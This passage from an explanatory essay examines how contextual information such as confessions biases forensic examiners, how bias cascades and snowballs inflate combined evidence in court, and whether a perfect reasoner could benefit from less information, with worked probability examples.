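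The technique has also helped experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price that was either high or low. The suggestion had less effect on those who first gave reasons why it might be wrong.

Whether considering an alternative reduces bias depends on how people do it. Barbara O'Brien (2009) asked participants to read a mock police file and name a suspect partway through, which led them to interpret later evidence against that person. Writing down why the suspect might be the wrong one reduced the bias, but writing down other possible suspects did not. A form that asks a fingerprint examiner to state the alternative hypothesis may therefore achieve little unless she also has to give reasons for it. Asking for too many reasons can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who had to list ten ways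 an event could have turned out differently came to see the actual outcome as more inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that there were few.

Training can have a lasting effect on bias. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested a video and a computer game that taught people about several biases, including confirmation bias and anchoring. The game, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and by at least 24 per cent two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19 per cent at both times. These are substantial effects for a single session, but participants were solving written problems that tested for the biases they had just studied. The study did not test whether such training helps an expert in a case like comparing fingerprints after hearing about a confession.

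A reduction of about a third would still leave a considerable error. Suppose a confession raises an examiner's likelihood ratio from 1,000 to 5,000, and training removes 32 per cent of the bias, measured on a logarithmic scale because bias factors multiply. Her remaining bias factor would be

5^0.68 ≈ 3

and she would report about 3,000. That could change her conclusion if 3,000 fell below her threshold for an identification. The figure she gave a court would still be three times too high.

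There is little direct evidence from forensic work. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) describes research on reducing bias in forensic psychological assessment as "in its infancy" and cites numerous studies in which people failed to prevent or correct a bias despite knowing about it or being strongly motivated to avoid it. Nobody seems to have measured how much considering the opposite helps a fingerprint examiner who already knows about a confession.

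Reasoning about the influence would probably help a fingerprint examiner most if it sent her back to the prints. If she asks what she would expect to see had someone else left the trace, she has a reason to look for differences and question doubtful features, and she may find something her first judgement left out. In the Mayfield case, an examiner who asked this question would have had to account for the whole section of the print that did not fit. An examiner who only rethinks the figure she has already reached has a reason to lower it but no indication of how far.

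## What happens when one biased opinion reaches the next expert and the court?

An examiner's conclusion goes to detectives, other experts and eventually the fact-finder, and none of them can tell how much of it is based on the prints. In *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, Dror, Morgan and colleagues distinguish two ways bias can spread from one person to the next.

In a bias cascade, the same irrelevant information passes from one stage of an inquiry to later stages and biases each of them. Dror's *Biased and Biasing* gives the example of a suicide that the police mistake for a homicide. They tell the crime scene investigator that it was a homicide, and she may then fail to collect evidence that points to suicide. The pathologist hears the same thing before the autopsy, and it may affect how he interprets the injuries. The information can bias both of them even if neither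 knows what the other concluded.

In a bias snowball, experts learn one another's conclusions about different pieces of evidence. For example, an examiner comparing a bite mark with a suspect's teeth may know that DNA from the bite matched the suspect. If this makes her more likely to see a match, her opinion partly reflects the DNA. A third expert who hears both results has more reason to expect a match than the bite-mark examiner did. Influence can also pass back from lawyers to experts. *Biased and Biasing* describes prosecutors who ask experts to reconsider a conclusion or reword a report to strengthen the case, and defence lawyers who may do the same with their own experts.

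The two effects often occur together. Cuellar and colleagues point out that a cascade becomes a snowball once the experts start telling each other their results.

### How one confession counts twice

In another version of the invented case, the prior odds are still 1 to 100 and the confession is still 20 times as probable if the suspect left the trace as if someone else did. But the print is smudged and supports a likelihood ratio of only 10. The examiner has heard about the confession and unintentionally gives it full weight, so she reports a ratio of 200. The fact-finder hears about the confession from a detective and about the print from the examiner, assumes the two are independent, and multiplies their likelihood ratios.

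| | Correct calculation | Double counting |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| Confession | × 20 | × 20 |
| Fingerprint report | × 10 | × 200 |
| Final odds | 2 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| Probability that the suspect left the trace | 67% | 98% |

On the evidence, the chance that somebody else left the print is one in three, but the fact-finder puts it at one in 41. Even if the confession raised the examiner's ratio only fivefold, to 50, the final odds would be 10 to 1, or one chance in 11 that somebody else left the print.

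The fact-finder's mistake is to multiply by the whole report. After taking the confession into account, the fact-finder should ask only what the report adds to it. If R is the report and C the confession, the correct ratio is

P(R | H, C) / P(R | A, C)

A fact-finder who knew that this examiner always multiplies her ratio by 20 when she hears of a confession could divide a reported 200 by 20 to get 10. But *Contextual bias and cross-contamination in the forensic sciences* (Edmond, Tangen and colleagues, 2015) explains that forensic reports do not record the irrelevant information that analysts received. Lawyers then present the results in court as separate lines of evidence that corroborate one another.

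The same problem can defeat the rules on inadmissible evidence. Suppose the judge excludes the confession and the jurors ignore it completely. The smudged print alone supports odds of 1 to 10, but the jurors multiply 1/100 by the reported 200 and arrive at 2 to 1, because the fingerprint report already reflects the confession.

The error grows quickly if more experts hear about the confession. If a DNA analyst and a handwriting expert also give it full weight, the fact-finder counts it four times, once directly and three times through the experts, and multiplies the odds by 20⁴, or 160,000, instead of 20. This would not happen if one person combined all the evidence once. Dror, Morgan and colleagues therefore want examiners to keep to their own speciality and leave the combining to a detective, a jury or a forensic case manager.

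### Five experts in sequence

Cuellar and colleagues extend their model of a single examiner to several experts who each examine a different item. The second expert learns the first one's odds as well as other facts about the suspect. In simplified form,

second expert's odds = correct odds × bias from irrelevant facts × bias from the first expert's errors

The first bias factor can arise even if the first expert was right, since an accurate DNA result is still irrelevant to how two fingerprints look. The other factor has three parts. A colleague's confident match may make the second expert more willing to fill gaps in a blurred trace or to give more weight to the suspect's background. She may also trust the colleague too much because she doesn't allow for the biases in his work. In the model, the fact-finder believes the experts worked separately and multiplies their results, which multiplies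 their bias factors too.

Bias can build up this way even if the experts never communicate. In the earlier example of a trait found in 15 per cent of people, the examiner's false belief gave a bias factor of 2 for a suspect with the trait and about 0.82 for one without it. Suppose five experts all hold this belief and learn whether the suspect has the trait. Their combined bias factor is 2⁵, or 32, if he has it and 0.82⁵, or about 0.38, if he does not.

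These are the same extremes as for one examiner who learns about five traits, but they affect different numbers of people. Hardly anyone has all five traits, and the errors for a single examiner balance on average. With one trait and five experts, 15 per cent of suspects receive the full factor of 32. The average is then

0.15 × 32 + 0.85 × 0.38 ≈ 5.1

so the errors no longer balance. The experts repeat the same mistake about the same people, and the fact-finder treats each repetition as new evidence.

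To compare a cascade with a snowball, Cuellar and colleagues ran a simulation 1,000 times. It has ten suspects and five experts, who examine one piece of evidence each, in order. A piece of evidence has a 50 per cent chance of matching the suspect if he is the source and a 25 per cent chance if he isn't. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a non-match has a ratio of 0.50/0.75, or 2/3. In the snowball version, each expert also knows the earlier results and gives earlier matches too much weight. This multiplies her odds by

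1 + number of earlier matches

The first expert hears of no earlier matches, so her factor is 1. If the first four experts all find a match, the fifth expert's factor is 5. The growth in bias is therefore partly built into the simulation, which illustrates what would happen if experts behaved this way but is not evidence that they do.

Cuellar and colleagues also assumed that this bias runs in only one direction, so earlier matches raise an expert's odds but earlier non-matches never lower them. A real expert who hears that a colleague has cleared the suspect might well lean towards excluding him too, which would protect some innocent people and help some guilty ones.

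The rule also makes the outcome depend heavily on the order of the results. Consider an innocent suspect with two matches and three non-matches, as about a quarter of innocent suspects would have in this simulation. With ten suspects the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the correct final odds are

1/9 × 2² × (2/3)³ ≈ 0.13

or about 1 to 8. If the two matches come first, the five experts' factors are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54. Leaving out the other biases, a fact-finder who combines their reports arrives at about 7 to 1 that the suspect is the source. If the two matches come last, the factors multiply to only 2, and the fact-finder arrives at about 1 to 4. The same five results favour guilt in one order and innocence in the other.

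### Is an unbiased estimate out of reach?

Cuellar and colleagues write that after a cascade or a snowball it is "impossible to return to an unbiased estimate" of the odds that all the evidence supports. This is true for a fact-finder who has only the experts' reported odds and does not know how biased they are, because many combinations of evidence and bias would produce the same figures, as with a single examiner's report.

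That claim is too strong as a general statement, even for the simulation. Earlier results in the simulation change the odds that later experts report, but not whether the later evidence matches. Anyone who knew which of the five results were matches could ignore the reported odds, multiply the prior odds by 2 for each match and by 2/3 for each non-match, and get exactly the unbiased answer.

In a real case, a list of conclusions would not be enough to correct the bias, because bias may have turned a non-match into a match. New experts would have to go back to the prints or the DNA sample. They could recover an unbiased estimate if the original material survives and they know neither the irrelevant facts nor each other's results. They would also have to re-examine every item the bias affected. If bias made five experts each double the odds, repeating one examination would reduce the combined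 error only from a factor of 32 to a factor of 16. The new experts might still make ordinary mistakes, but not ones caused by the confession or the suspect's background.

Re-examination can't help with evidence that nobody collected. ISHI News' *The Effects of Bias on Crime Scene Investigators* reports another result from van den Eeden and colleagues' mock crime scene. Participants led to expect a murder secured the most traces, and those led to expect a suicide secured the fewest. In a real case, traces that an investigator doesn't collect may be gone by the time anyone questions the first impression.

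### Bones and clothing

Dror, Morgan and colleagues warn that in some places the people who collect evidence at a crime scene also analyse it in the laboratory. Nakhaeizadeh, Morgan and colleagues (2018), in *Cascading Bias of Initial Exposure to Information at the Crime Scene*, tested this arrangement with 38 participants. Some excavated a mock grave containing a cast of a male skeleton in either women's or gender-neutral clothes, then assessed the skeleton's sex from the bones. A control group assessed the same cast without seeing any clothing. The participants' conclusions depended strongly on what they had seen, and only one person in the group that had found women's clothes identified the skeleton as male.

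Clothing is a reasonable clue to the sex of a dead person, but it is irrelevant to an assessment of the bones. If an anthropologist lets the clothes influence her report, an investigator who then considers both the report and the clothes counts the clothes twice.

Hackman, Davies and colleagues (2018), in a commentary on the experiment, object that the participants were master's students with no forensic experience, whom the researchers misleadingly called "nonworking" experts. In their view, the experiment shows only that inexperienced students may be biased. The objection is fair if the result is used to estimate how often professional anthropologists go wrong, but it does not explain the difference between the groups. Experience did not protect against bias at van den Eeden's mock crime scene, although that was a different task. Because the same people did both the excavation and the assessment,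 the experiment also does not show how much bias would remain if one person excavated the body and sent a written account to another.

An earlier experiment comes closer to a snowball, because the irrelevant information was another forensic result. In *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Anthropology*, Nakhaeizadeh, Morgan and Dror (2014) asked 41 people to assess an ambiguous skeleton, and told some of them what a DNA test had supposedly shown. According to Pacific Standard's *How Does Bias Affect Forensics Experts?*, 69 per cent of those given no DNA result judged the skeleton to be female, compared with 14 per cent of those told that the DNA was male and 100 per cent of those told that it was female. The supposed result also affected estimates of age and ancestry. If the DNA test had been wrong, the anthropologists' agreement would have made the mistake look well supported.

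### Confessions, eyewitnesses and alibis

A confession can also change what witnesses say. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* (Sauerland, Krix and colleagues, 2023) summarises experiments in which eyewitnesses often changed their choice in an identity parade after hearing that a suspect had confessed. Some did so even when the real culprit was not in the parade.

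The psychologists Hasel and Kassin found that a confession can lead a witness to make an identification they would not otherwise have made. Hasel told ASIS International (2009) that a court should count the confession and the identification as one piece of evidence. Counting them separately is the extreme form of double counting, since the witness adds nothing to the confession. Robert Shomer, who has testified about eyewitnesses in more than a thousand trials, told the same publication that the independence of evidence is a "fiction".

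A confession can also remove evidence in the suspect's favour. In an experiment by Marion and colleagues, described by Sauerland and colleagues, each participant worked in a laboratory, separated by a partition from an actor posing as another participant. The experimenter then reported that money had disappeared from the office next door, and 92 per cent of participants confirmed that the actor had been in the room throughout. The experimenter told some of these alibi witnesses that the actor had confessed and others that she had denied the theft. After a confession, 45 per cent maintained the alibi, compared with 95 per cent after a denial. Only 20 per cent maintained it when the experimenter also hinted that supporting the actor might make them look like accomplices.

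The participants could not see the actor, so they could reasonably wonder whether they had missed her leaving. But a court goes wrong when it treats the confession and the missing alibi as separate facts. Suppose a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by 20 and a firm alibi would divide them by 5. Together they should multiply the odds by 4. If news of the confession persuades the witness to withdraw the alibi, the court hears only the confession and multiplies the odds by 20.

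Sauerland and colleagues tested whether other incriminating evidence has the same effect. In their version, the experimenter's phone went missing, and all 109 participants in the final sample initially gave the actor an alibi. When they returned a few days later, the experimenter told one group that a witness had identified the actor from a photograph, and another that a camera had recorded her entering the room where the phone had been. A third group heard of no new evidence. The table shows how many participants then supported the alibi without reservation.

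| Evidence against the actor | In conversation | In a signed statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 81% |
| Identification from a photograph | 31% | 47% |
| Camera footage | 31% | 47% |

The difference was statistically significant in the signed statements but not in conversation. Even in the group that heard no new evidence, support in conversation fell from 89 per cent in the first session to 57 per cent. By then the experimenter had told everyone that she suspected the actor, which may have made some people hesitate. The researchers also excluded 69 people who did not believe the story and 63 because of experimenters' mistakes, though results from the second group showed a similar decline between sessions.

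The new evidence did not detectably change what participants believed. All three groups remained fairly confident that the actor had stayed in the room (7.7 out of 10 on average), and their ratings did not differ significantly. The evidence seems to have made people less willing to commit themselves, without convincing them that they had been wrong. A court that saw only the weaker statement could easily mistake this caution for doubt about the alibi.

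Similar things happened in the cases of John Kogut and Barry Laughman, who were both innocent. Kogut's alibi witnesses withdrew their support after the police told them that he had confessed. Two witnesses reported seeing the victim alive after the time of the killing given in Laughman's confession, and the police sent them home. Sauerland and colleagues recommend recording interviews with alibi witnesses and telling the court about any earlier statement that a witness later withdraws. Such a record can preserve what the witness said before hearing about the confession, which a new interview cannot recover.

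### What agreement is worth

The value of agreement between experts depends on how likely the later experts would have been to disagree if the first had been wrong. Suppose an expert reports a match in 90 per cent of cases where the suspect is the source and in 5 per cent of cases where he isn't. One reported match has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18. If a second expert has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, two reported matches have a ratio of 18², or 324.

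Now suppose the second expert knows that the first has reported a match. She confirms 98 per cent of correct matches but also 60 per cent of mistaken ones. Her agreement therefore multiplies the first expert's ratio by only 98/60, or about 1.6, which brings the combined ratio to 29. If she always agreed with the first expert, her opinion would add no evidence.

In the Mayfield case, four experts agreed that the print was his, and the last three knew of an earlier identification. With the error rates above, four independent matches would have a combined ratio of about 105,000. If each of the last three matches multiplied the ratio by only about 1.6, the total would be about 78. These error rates are invented, but they show how much of the apparent strength of such agreement can depend on assuming that the matches are independent.

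Even if the other experts had not known the first conclusion, their errors would not have been fully independent. Mayfield's print resembled Daoud's, so examiners working separately could have made the same mistake. When the evidence itself is misleading, agreement between experts is less reliable than multiplying their error rates would suggest, even if they share no information.

*Biased and Biasing* makes a similar point about the justice system, using the Swiss cheese model from accident prevention. Each check is like a slice with holes, and an error gets through only where the holes line up. The police, the laboratory and the prosecutors can catch one another's mistakes. If each misses one error in ten, independently of the others, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all miss the same errors because they have heard the same story, one in ten gets through.

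In April 2024 an Oregon circuit court excluded evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusion, because the second examiner knew that conclusion before starting.

A second expert's disagreement can be more informative if she knew the first expert's conclusion. On the figures above, an expert who knows about the first match rejects 2 per cent of correct matches and 40 per cent of mistaken ones, so her rejection divides the odds that the suspect is the source by 20. An expert who works separately fails to report a match in 10 per cent of cases where the suspect is the source and 95 per cent where he isn't, so her disagreement divides the odds by 9.5. The first expert's match had multiplied the odds by 18, so disagreement from a colleague who knew about it slightly more than cancels it.

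## Would a perfect reasoner ever be better off with less information?

So far, knowing about a confession has seemed likely to bias a fingerprint examiner. Yet philosophers of probability usually accept the principle of total evidence, which tells people to use all the relevant information they have when they judge how probable a hypothesis is. Rudolf Carnap, who did most to establish the principle, thought everybody would condemn a judge who disregarded relevant facts about a defendant's guilt, as Sikorski and Gebharter (2025) recall in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*.

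The principle is surprisingly hard to justify. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer pointed out that a horse has one probability of winning given who the jockey is, and another given everything known about the race. He asked why we should bet on the second if each is correct relative to its evidence. I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that, for someone who reasons and chooses perfectly, free information never lowers expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

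### Why free information should not hurt

Take a judge with two possible actions, to convict or acquit, and two possible states of the world, in which the defendant is guilty or innocent. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1, acquitting a guilty person −1 and convicting an innocent person −10. The judge thinks the defendant is 80 per cent likely to be guilty, so

convict: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2

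acquit: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6

and she acquits. To convict, she would have to be about 85 per cent sure, which is odds of 5.5 to 1.

Someone now offers her a free test that is positive for 90 per cent of guilty people and 10 per cent of innocent ones. The table splits each action's expected utility by test result. For example, convicting after a positive result contributes 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × (−10) = 0.52.

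| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 0.52 | −1.72 | −1.20 |
| Acquit | −0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 |

Without the test, the judge has to choose a single row, so her best total is −0.60. With the test, she can choose the better figure in each column, convicting after a positive result and acquitting after a negative one, for a total of 0.52 + 0.10 = 0.62.

The proof works for any numbers in the table. The judge can still choose the same row in both columns, which gives her what she would have had without the test. Choosing the best figure in each column therefore never gives less than the best row. It gives more unless one action is best whatever the result, as it would be if the test were too weak to take her above 85 per cent. The same reasoning applies to any number of states, actions and results.

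Strictly, this shows only that she should accept new information, while Carnap's principle concerns information she already has. Good replied that looking something up in one's own records is also a free observation. On this view, a judge who ignores a page of the file is declining a free observation.

### Where the theorem stops applying

In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler lists what the theorem assumes about the person. She must be certain that she will choose the action with the highest expected utility, that her preferences will stay the same, and that she will revise her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The information must also be free and require no time or attention.

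Even if all this holds, the theorem guarantees a gain only by the person's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose half of guilty defendants and half of innocent ones have some trait, but the judge believes that two thirds of the guilty and one third of the innocent have it. If she learns that the defendant has the trait, her odds of guilt rise from 4:1 to 8:1 and she convicts. If she learns that he lacks it, they fall to 2:1 and she acquits. By her own figures, learning whether he has the trait raises her expected utility from −0.6 to about −0.27. In fact, following Good's advice lowers her expected utility to −0.9, because half the time she now convicts a defendant who is still only 80 per cent likely to be guilty.

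A person may also doubt that she will respond to information properly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that such doubts can make it irrational to accept free, relevant information. An examiner who suspects that a confession would sway her too much therefore has a good reason to avoid hearing about it, even by the standards of decision theory. She can do this without knowing how large the effect would be, which she would need to know to correct for it afterwards.

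Wheeler argues that less information can be better even for people who reason perfectly. In one of his examples, two players don't know which of two equally likely situations they are in. The second player has a safe move that earns her 2, and two risky moves that each earn 3 in one situation and nothing in the other. The risky moves average only 1.5, so she plays safe. The first player expects this and cooperates, and both earn 2. If the second player learns which situation they are in, and the first player knows this, he expects her to take the risky move that earns 3. That would leave him with nothing, so he protects himself, and she then earns at most 1.5. The information harms her because the other player reacts to her having it. Similarly, a court that knew an examiner had read the whole police file might give her report less weight.

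His other example involves only one person, who cannot put an exact figure on a probability. She thinks that Germany's chance of winning the next football World Cup is somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent. Someone tosses a fair coin and offers her a bet. She wins a euro if Germany wins and the coin shows heads, or if Germany fails and it shows tails, and otherwise she loses a euro. Whatever Germany's chance p may be, her chance of winning the bet is

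p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2

so the bet is worth exactly nothing on average, which is better than paying 50 cents to avoid it. If she first sees that the coin shows heads, the bet depends on Germany alone, and her chance of winning could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. In the worst case she expects to lose 80 cents. If she judges each option by its worst case, she will now pay the 50 cents, and she would do the same after tails. She would therefore prefer not to see the coin.

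This result depends on judging by the worst case, which is only one of several rules for people with inexact probabilities. Good's proof still covers anyone with exact probabilities. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, also doubt the theorem and suggest better advice, which is to make your action depend on the answer to a question. That advice suits the examiner well, because her report should depend on how well the prints agree. A confession makes the report depend partly on the answer to a different question.

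Good's theorem describes one person who both receives the information and makes the decision. This is its most important restriction for forensic science, where the examiner receives the information but a judge or jury decides.

### The case for context

Some forensic scientists think that efforts to protect examiners from bias have gone too far. *The Sydney Declaration* (Roux, Bucht and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known statement of this view. It sets out seven principles developed by sixteen forensic scientists, the last of which is that findings "acquire meaning in context". Roux and colleagues reject what they call the extreme view, that scientists should know nothing about the case, and they want scientists with broad training to investigate the crime scene from the start. They worry that laboratories have turned scientists into technicians who analyse whatever the police send them.

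Undark, an online science magazine, describes two cases that show what such scientists can add. In one, a prisoner in hospital shot and killed the police officer guarding him, then claimed self-defence. The police found nothing at the scene to contradict him, but a forensic scientist who re-examined the scene showed that he had planned the attack. In the other, from 2017, Scottish specialists in firearms, DNA and fingerprints worked together on a gun. Laboratories had previously swabbed only the outside of guns, but the firearms specialist took this one apart and found blood inside, which led to a man connected with an illegal firearms network.

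Both cases are good arguments for involving scientists in deciding where to look and what to collect, but neither shows that an examiner comparing two fingerprints needs to know who has confessed. Roux and colleagues accept that irrelevant information causes bias, and they rely on the scientist's "strong ethics" to separate it from useful context. But an examiner can be honest and still not know how far a confession has influenced her.

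Ignorance can do harm. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, cites cases collected by Keith Inman and Norah Rudin in which laboratories misunderstood the facts and ran tests that were useless or damaging to the investigation. Inman and Rudin once urged scientists to learn as much as possible about each case, although they later accepted that some work should be blind. Some context could not help anyone interpret a DNA profile. Thompson quotes an example from his own collection of DNA analysts' notes, in which an analyst in Virginia recorded that detectives suspected a man of other rapes and added, "Need this case to put S. away", where S stood for the suspect.

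In the Open University's *CSI*, the psychologists Lee Curley and James Munro make the bolder claim that context may improve the comparison itself. They argue that a suspect's fingerprints are more likely than not to match those from the scene, so a confession that pushes an examiner towards a match will usually push her in the right direction. In the academic version of this argument, which Thompson quotes as the opposing view, they and their co-authors write that irrelevant information "may even promote accurate decision-making". Curley and Munro also mention a rape and homicide case in which a laboratory missed crucial blood evidence because detectives had told it to look only for semen, but that is another example of a bad decision about what to test. They concede that jurors may wrongly treat the confession and the fingerprint as independent evidence.

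An Australian court wrongly convicted Farah Jama of sexual assault, almost entirely on DNA evidence. The DNA was his, but it had contaminated the specimen before the specimen reached the laboratory. Weyermann and Roux (2021), in *A different perspective on the forensic science crisis*, argue that someone might have suspected contamination sooner if the investigators had considered the DNA together with the lack of any other evidence against him. They are probably right, but the analyst did not have to be the one to do this. The risk of contamination is relevant to the analyst's task because it affects how probable a match is if the suspect is innocent, whereas the lack of other evidence affects the prior odds, which are the court's concern.

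In their paper *In Defence of Subjectivity*, the forensic statisticians Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026) also want the judge to supply the context and the expert to supply only the likelihood ratio. They warn against judging evidence in a "contextual vacuum". To illustrate how context matters, they suggest that a judge might start from odds of about 1 to 100 if the police found the suspect 500 metres from a burglary with no alibi, and from much lower odds if only a national database search linked him to it. But they think an expert who included prior odds in her report would be taking over part of the court's decision.

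The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests. Nearly everyone accepts that somebody who knows the case should help decide what evidence to collect and which tests to run. They disagree about whether the person who interprets a comparison should also know the facts that are relevant only to guilt.

### The criminalist's paradox

An examiner's accuracy and her usefulness to a court can move in opposite directions. Suppose a court hears from an eyewitness, a telephone expert and a fingerprint examiner, and follows the majority. The first two are each right in 80 per cent of cases and the examiner in 75 per cent, and their errors are independent. The court is right whenever at least two of them are:

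0.8 × 0.8 + 2 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.88

Suppose the examiner finds out what the eyewitness said and repeats it. Her accuracy rises from 75 to 80 per cent. But she and the eyewitness now always outvote the telephone expert, so the court is right only when the eyewitness is, and its accuracy falls from 88 to 80 per cent.

Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox. He wrote in 2010, as quoted by Sikorski and Gebharter, that analysts who use context to reach the right answer "make it more likely that the justice system will go wrong". The psychologist Jeff Kukucka similarly wrote, in reply to Curley and colleagues, that someone with no training could achieve respectable accuracy in fingerprint comparison by copying the DNA results, but that it would be absurd to call that person an expert.

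Sikorski and Gebharter regard the paradox as a counterexample to the principle of total evidence. In their example, a laboratory has tested the DNA in a poor-quality fingerprint, and the result implicates the suspect. The fingerprint examiner would reach a more reliable conclusion if she used the DNA result, as the principle requires, but her conclusion would then be less useful to the court. They think the same problem arises elsewhere in science. A researcher testing whether a substance is toxic should not let the results of earlier trials influence her data, because other people will want to combine her trial with the earlier ones.

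The example is consistent with the principle if we separate what the examiner believes from what she reports. In the invented case, a perfect reasoner who had heard about the confession could believe that all the evidence together multiplied the odds by 20,000 and still report 1,000 for the prints. The court could then count each fact only once. Such an examiner would not need blinding, but real examiners do because they cannot reliably separate the two figures.

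Even a perfect reasoner would mislead the court if it asked her whether the suspect left the print and she tried to be right as often as possible, because she would use the confession. Many American examiners are in roughly this position, because they report an identification rather than a likelihood ratio. Sikorski and Gebharter note that nobody has tested how this affects real verdicts and that such a study may be impossible, so the best evidence comes from models.

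### How a lower threshold weakens an identification

In his 2023 paper, Thompson models an examiner who reads the prints correctly but needs less similarity to report an identification after hearing incriminating facts. He based the model on a large study by Ulery and colleagues of fingerprint examiners' accuracy. The perceived similarity of two prints follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 if they come from different fingers, and an overlapping curve with a mean of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.54 if they come from the same finger. The examiners in the study behaved as if they reported an identification above 2.97, an exclusion below 1.21, and an inconclusive result in between.

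The likelihood ratio of a reported identification is the share of same-finger pairs above the threshold divided by the share of different-finger pairs above it. With the threshold at 2.97, Thompson puts this ratio at about 500. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 halves it to around 250, and each further quarter of a standard deviation roughly halves it again. At a threshold of 2, the examiner identifies 88 per cent of same-finger pairs and 2.2 per cent of different-finger pairs, and the ratio is 38.7. The parameters he states give slightly lower ratios, about 430 at the first threshold and 37 at the last, but a similar fall. Lowering the threshold from 2.97 to 2 makes false identifications about 15 times as common but increases true ones by only about a third.

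The court sees the same word, "identification", whichever threshold the examiner used. If it gives the report a weight of 500 when the true figure is 38.7, it overstates the evidence by a factor of about 13. If the prior odds that the suspect left the print were 1 to 100, the court would put the odds at 5 to 1 in favour, when the correct odds are about 5 to 2 against.

To see what this does to verdicts, Thompson simulated a simple legal system with one eyewitness and one fingerprint examiner. The eyewitness identifies 80 per cent of guilty suspects and 30 per cent of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the witness and the examiner identify the suspect, and acquits if the witness does not identify him or the examiner excludes him. If the witness identifies him and the fingerprint result is inconclusive, the chance of conviction is 50 per cent. Lowering the identification threshold from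 3.00 to 2.00 and the exclusion threshold from 1.25 to 0.25 raises the conviction rate from 62.4 to 74.4 per cent for guilty suspects and from 1.6 to 6.3 per cent for innocent ones.

The effect on the whole system depends on how many suspects are guilty. Thompson scores it with the same values as the judge's table above, multiplied by 100. Each pair of figures below gives the result with the higher thresholds first, then the lower ones.

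| Share of suspects who are guilty | Correct convictions (% of all cases) | False convictions (% of all cases) | Guilty suspects acquitted (% of all cases) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 → 7.4 | 1.45 → 5.67 | 3.8 → 2.6 | 77 → 33 |
| 50% | 31.2 → 37.2 | 0.80 → 3.15 | 18.8 → 12.8 | 54 → 40 |
| 90% | 56.2 → 67.0 | 0.16 → 0.63 | 33.8 → 23.0 | 31 → 47 |

Lower thresholds do great damage if most suspects are innocent. If nine in ten are guilty, lower thresholds improve the score, because the court convicts many more guilty people for each additional innocent one. This is the strongest point in favour of Curley and Munro's view. The result also depends on how much weight a false conviction is given. When half the suspects are guilty, the lower thresholds are worse only if one false conviction counts for more than about four false acquittals. When 90 per cent are guilty, it would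 have to count for more than about 45. Thompson counts one false conviction as ten false acquittals, in line with legal tradition, but notes that many members of the public think this is too high.

The paradox also appears in the simulation, in a milder form. Suppose half the suspects are guilty and the examiner lowers her thresholds only after hearing that the witness has identified the suspect. The verdicts are the same as if she had lowered them in every case, because the court acquits everyone the witness does not identify. In the cases where she does lower them, the model's parameters imply that her correct conclusions rise from 70 to 77 per cent and her wrong ones fall from about 5 to 2 per cent. She has good reason to think she is doing better, yet the system's score falls from 54 to 40. The score falls because false convictions, the worst kind of error, become four times as common,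 even though correct verdicts rise from 80 to 84 per cent.

False convictions rise in the simulation mainly because the lower exclusion threshold turns many correct exclusions into inconclusive results, half of which lead to conviction if the witness has identified the suspect. At the higher thresholds, more than 95 per cent of false convictions follow an inconclusive result, and few follow a false identification. If only the identification threshold fell, from 3 to 2, the share of innocent suspects convicted would rise from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent, and with half the suspects guilty, the score would improve from 54 to about 60. But if the court acquitted after every inconclusive result, the same change would make false convictions about 17 times as common, though still rare. An examiner who believes a suspect is guilty may well be reluctant to exclude him, so it is reasonable to lower both thresholds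 in the simulation. However, the size of the harm depends heavily on how courts treat an inconclusive result.

Thompson doesn't claim that his figures match real courts, and he gives several reasons why examiners should not adjust their thresholds to the case. They learn about the other evidence mainly from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or one-sided. In the simulation, an examiner who thought that 90 per cent of suspects were guilty would choose the lowest thresholds, and if the true share were 50 per cent, the score would be 32 instead of a possible 54. Examiners are also not responsible for weighing the whole case, and lower thresholds put innocent people at greater risk to convict others. He adds that any examiner who does adjust her threshold should at least tell the court.

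Reporting a likelihood ratio would remove the threshold, so bias could no longer enter through it. Thompson calls for research on whether context would still inflate the ratio.

### Why radiologists read the clinical history

Doctors routinely use context. Weyermann and Roux find it hard to imagine a doctor interpreting one symptom without considering the others to avoid bias. Radiology is the closest medical parallel to fingerprint comparison, since a specialist examines an image and reports to someone else. Yet radiologists normally read a scan alongside the patient's clinical history, which can improve their readings.

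This is partly because much of the history is task-relevant. A radiologist who knows that the patient's pain is at the base of the thumb knows where to look for a small fracture. An earlier operation can explain a shadow that might otherwise look like a tumour. These facts help her see and interpret what is in the image, just as knowing that a print was left on a curved surface helps a fingerprint examiner.

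Other parts of a patient's history only make a disease more likely, as a confession makes guilt more likely. Suppose the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 50 for patients in general, a fever multiplies them by 10, and a faint shadow on the scan multiplies them by 5, so that a patient with both has even odds. If the radiologist's opinion decides whether the patient is treated, she should use both facts, because she is then close to being the single decision-maker in Good's theorem. She may also reasonably accept more false alarms when a disease is likely, if a second scan or a few days' observation can correct them. A criminal court has fewer chances to correct a false conviction, and legal tradition treats a false conviction as much worse than a false acquittal.

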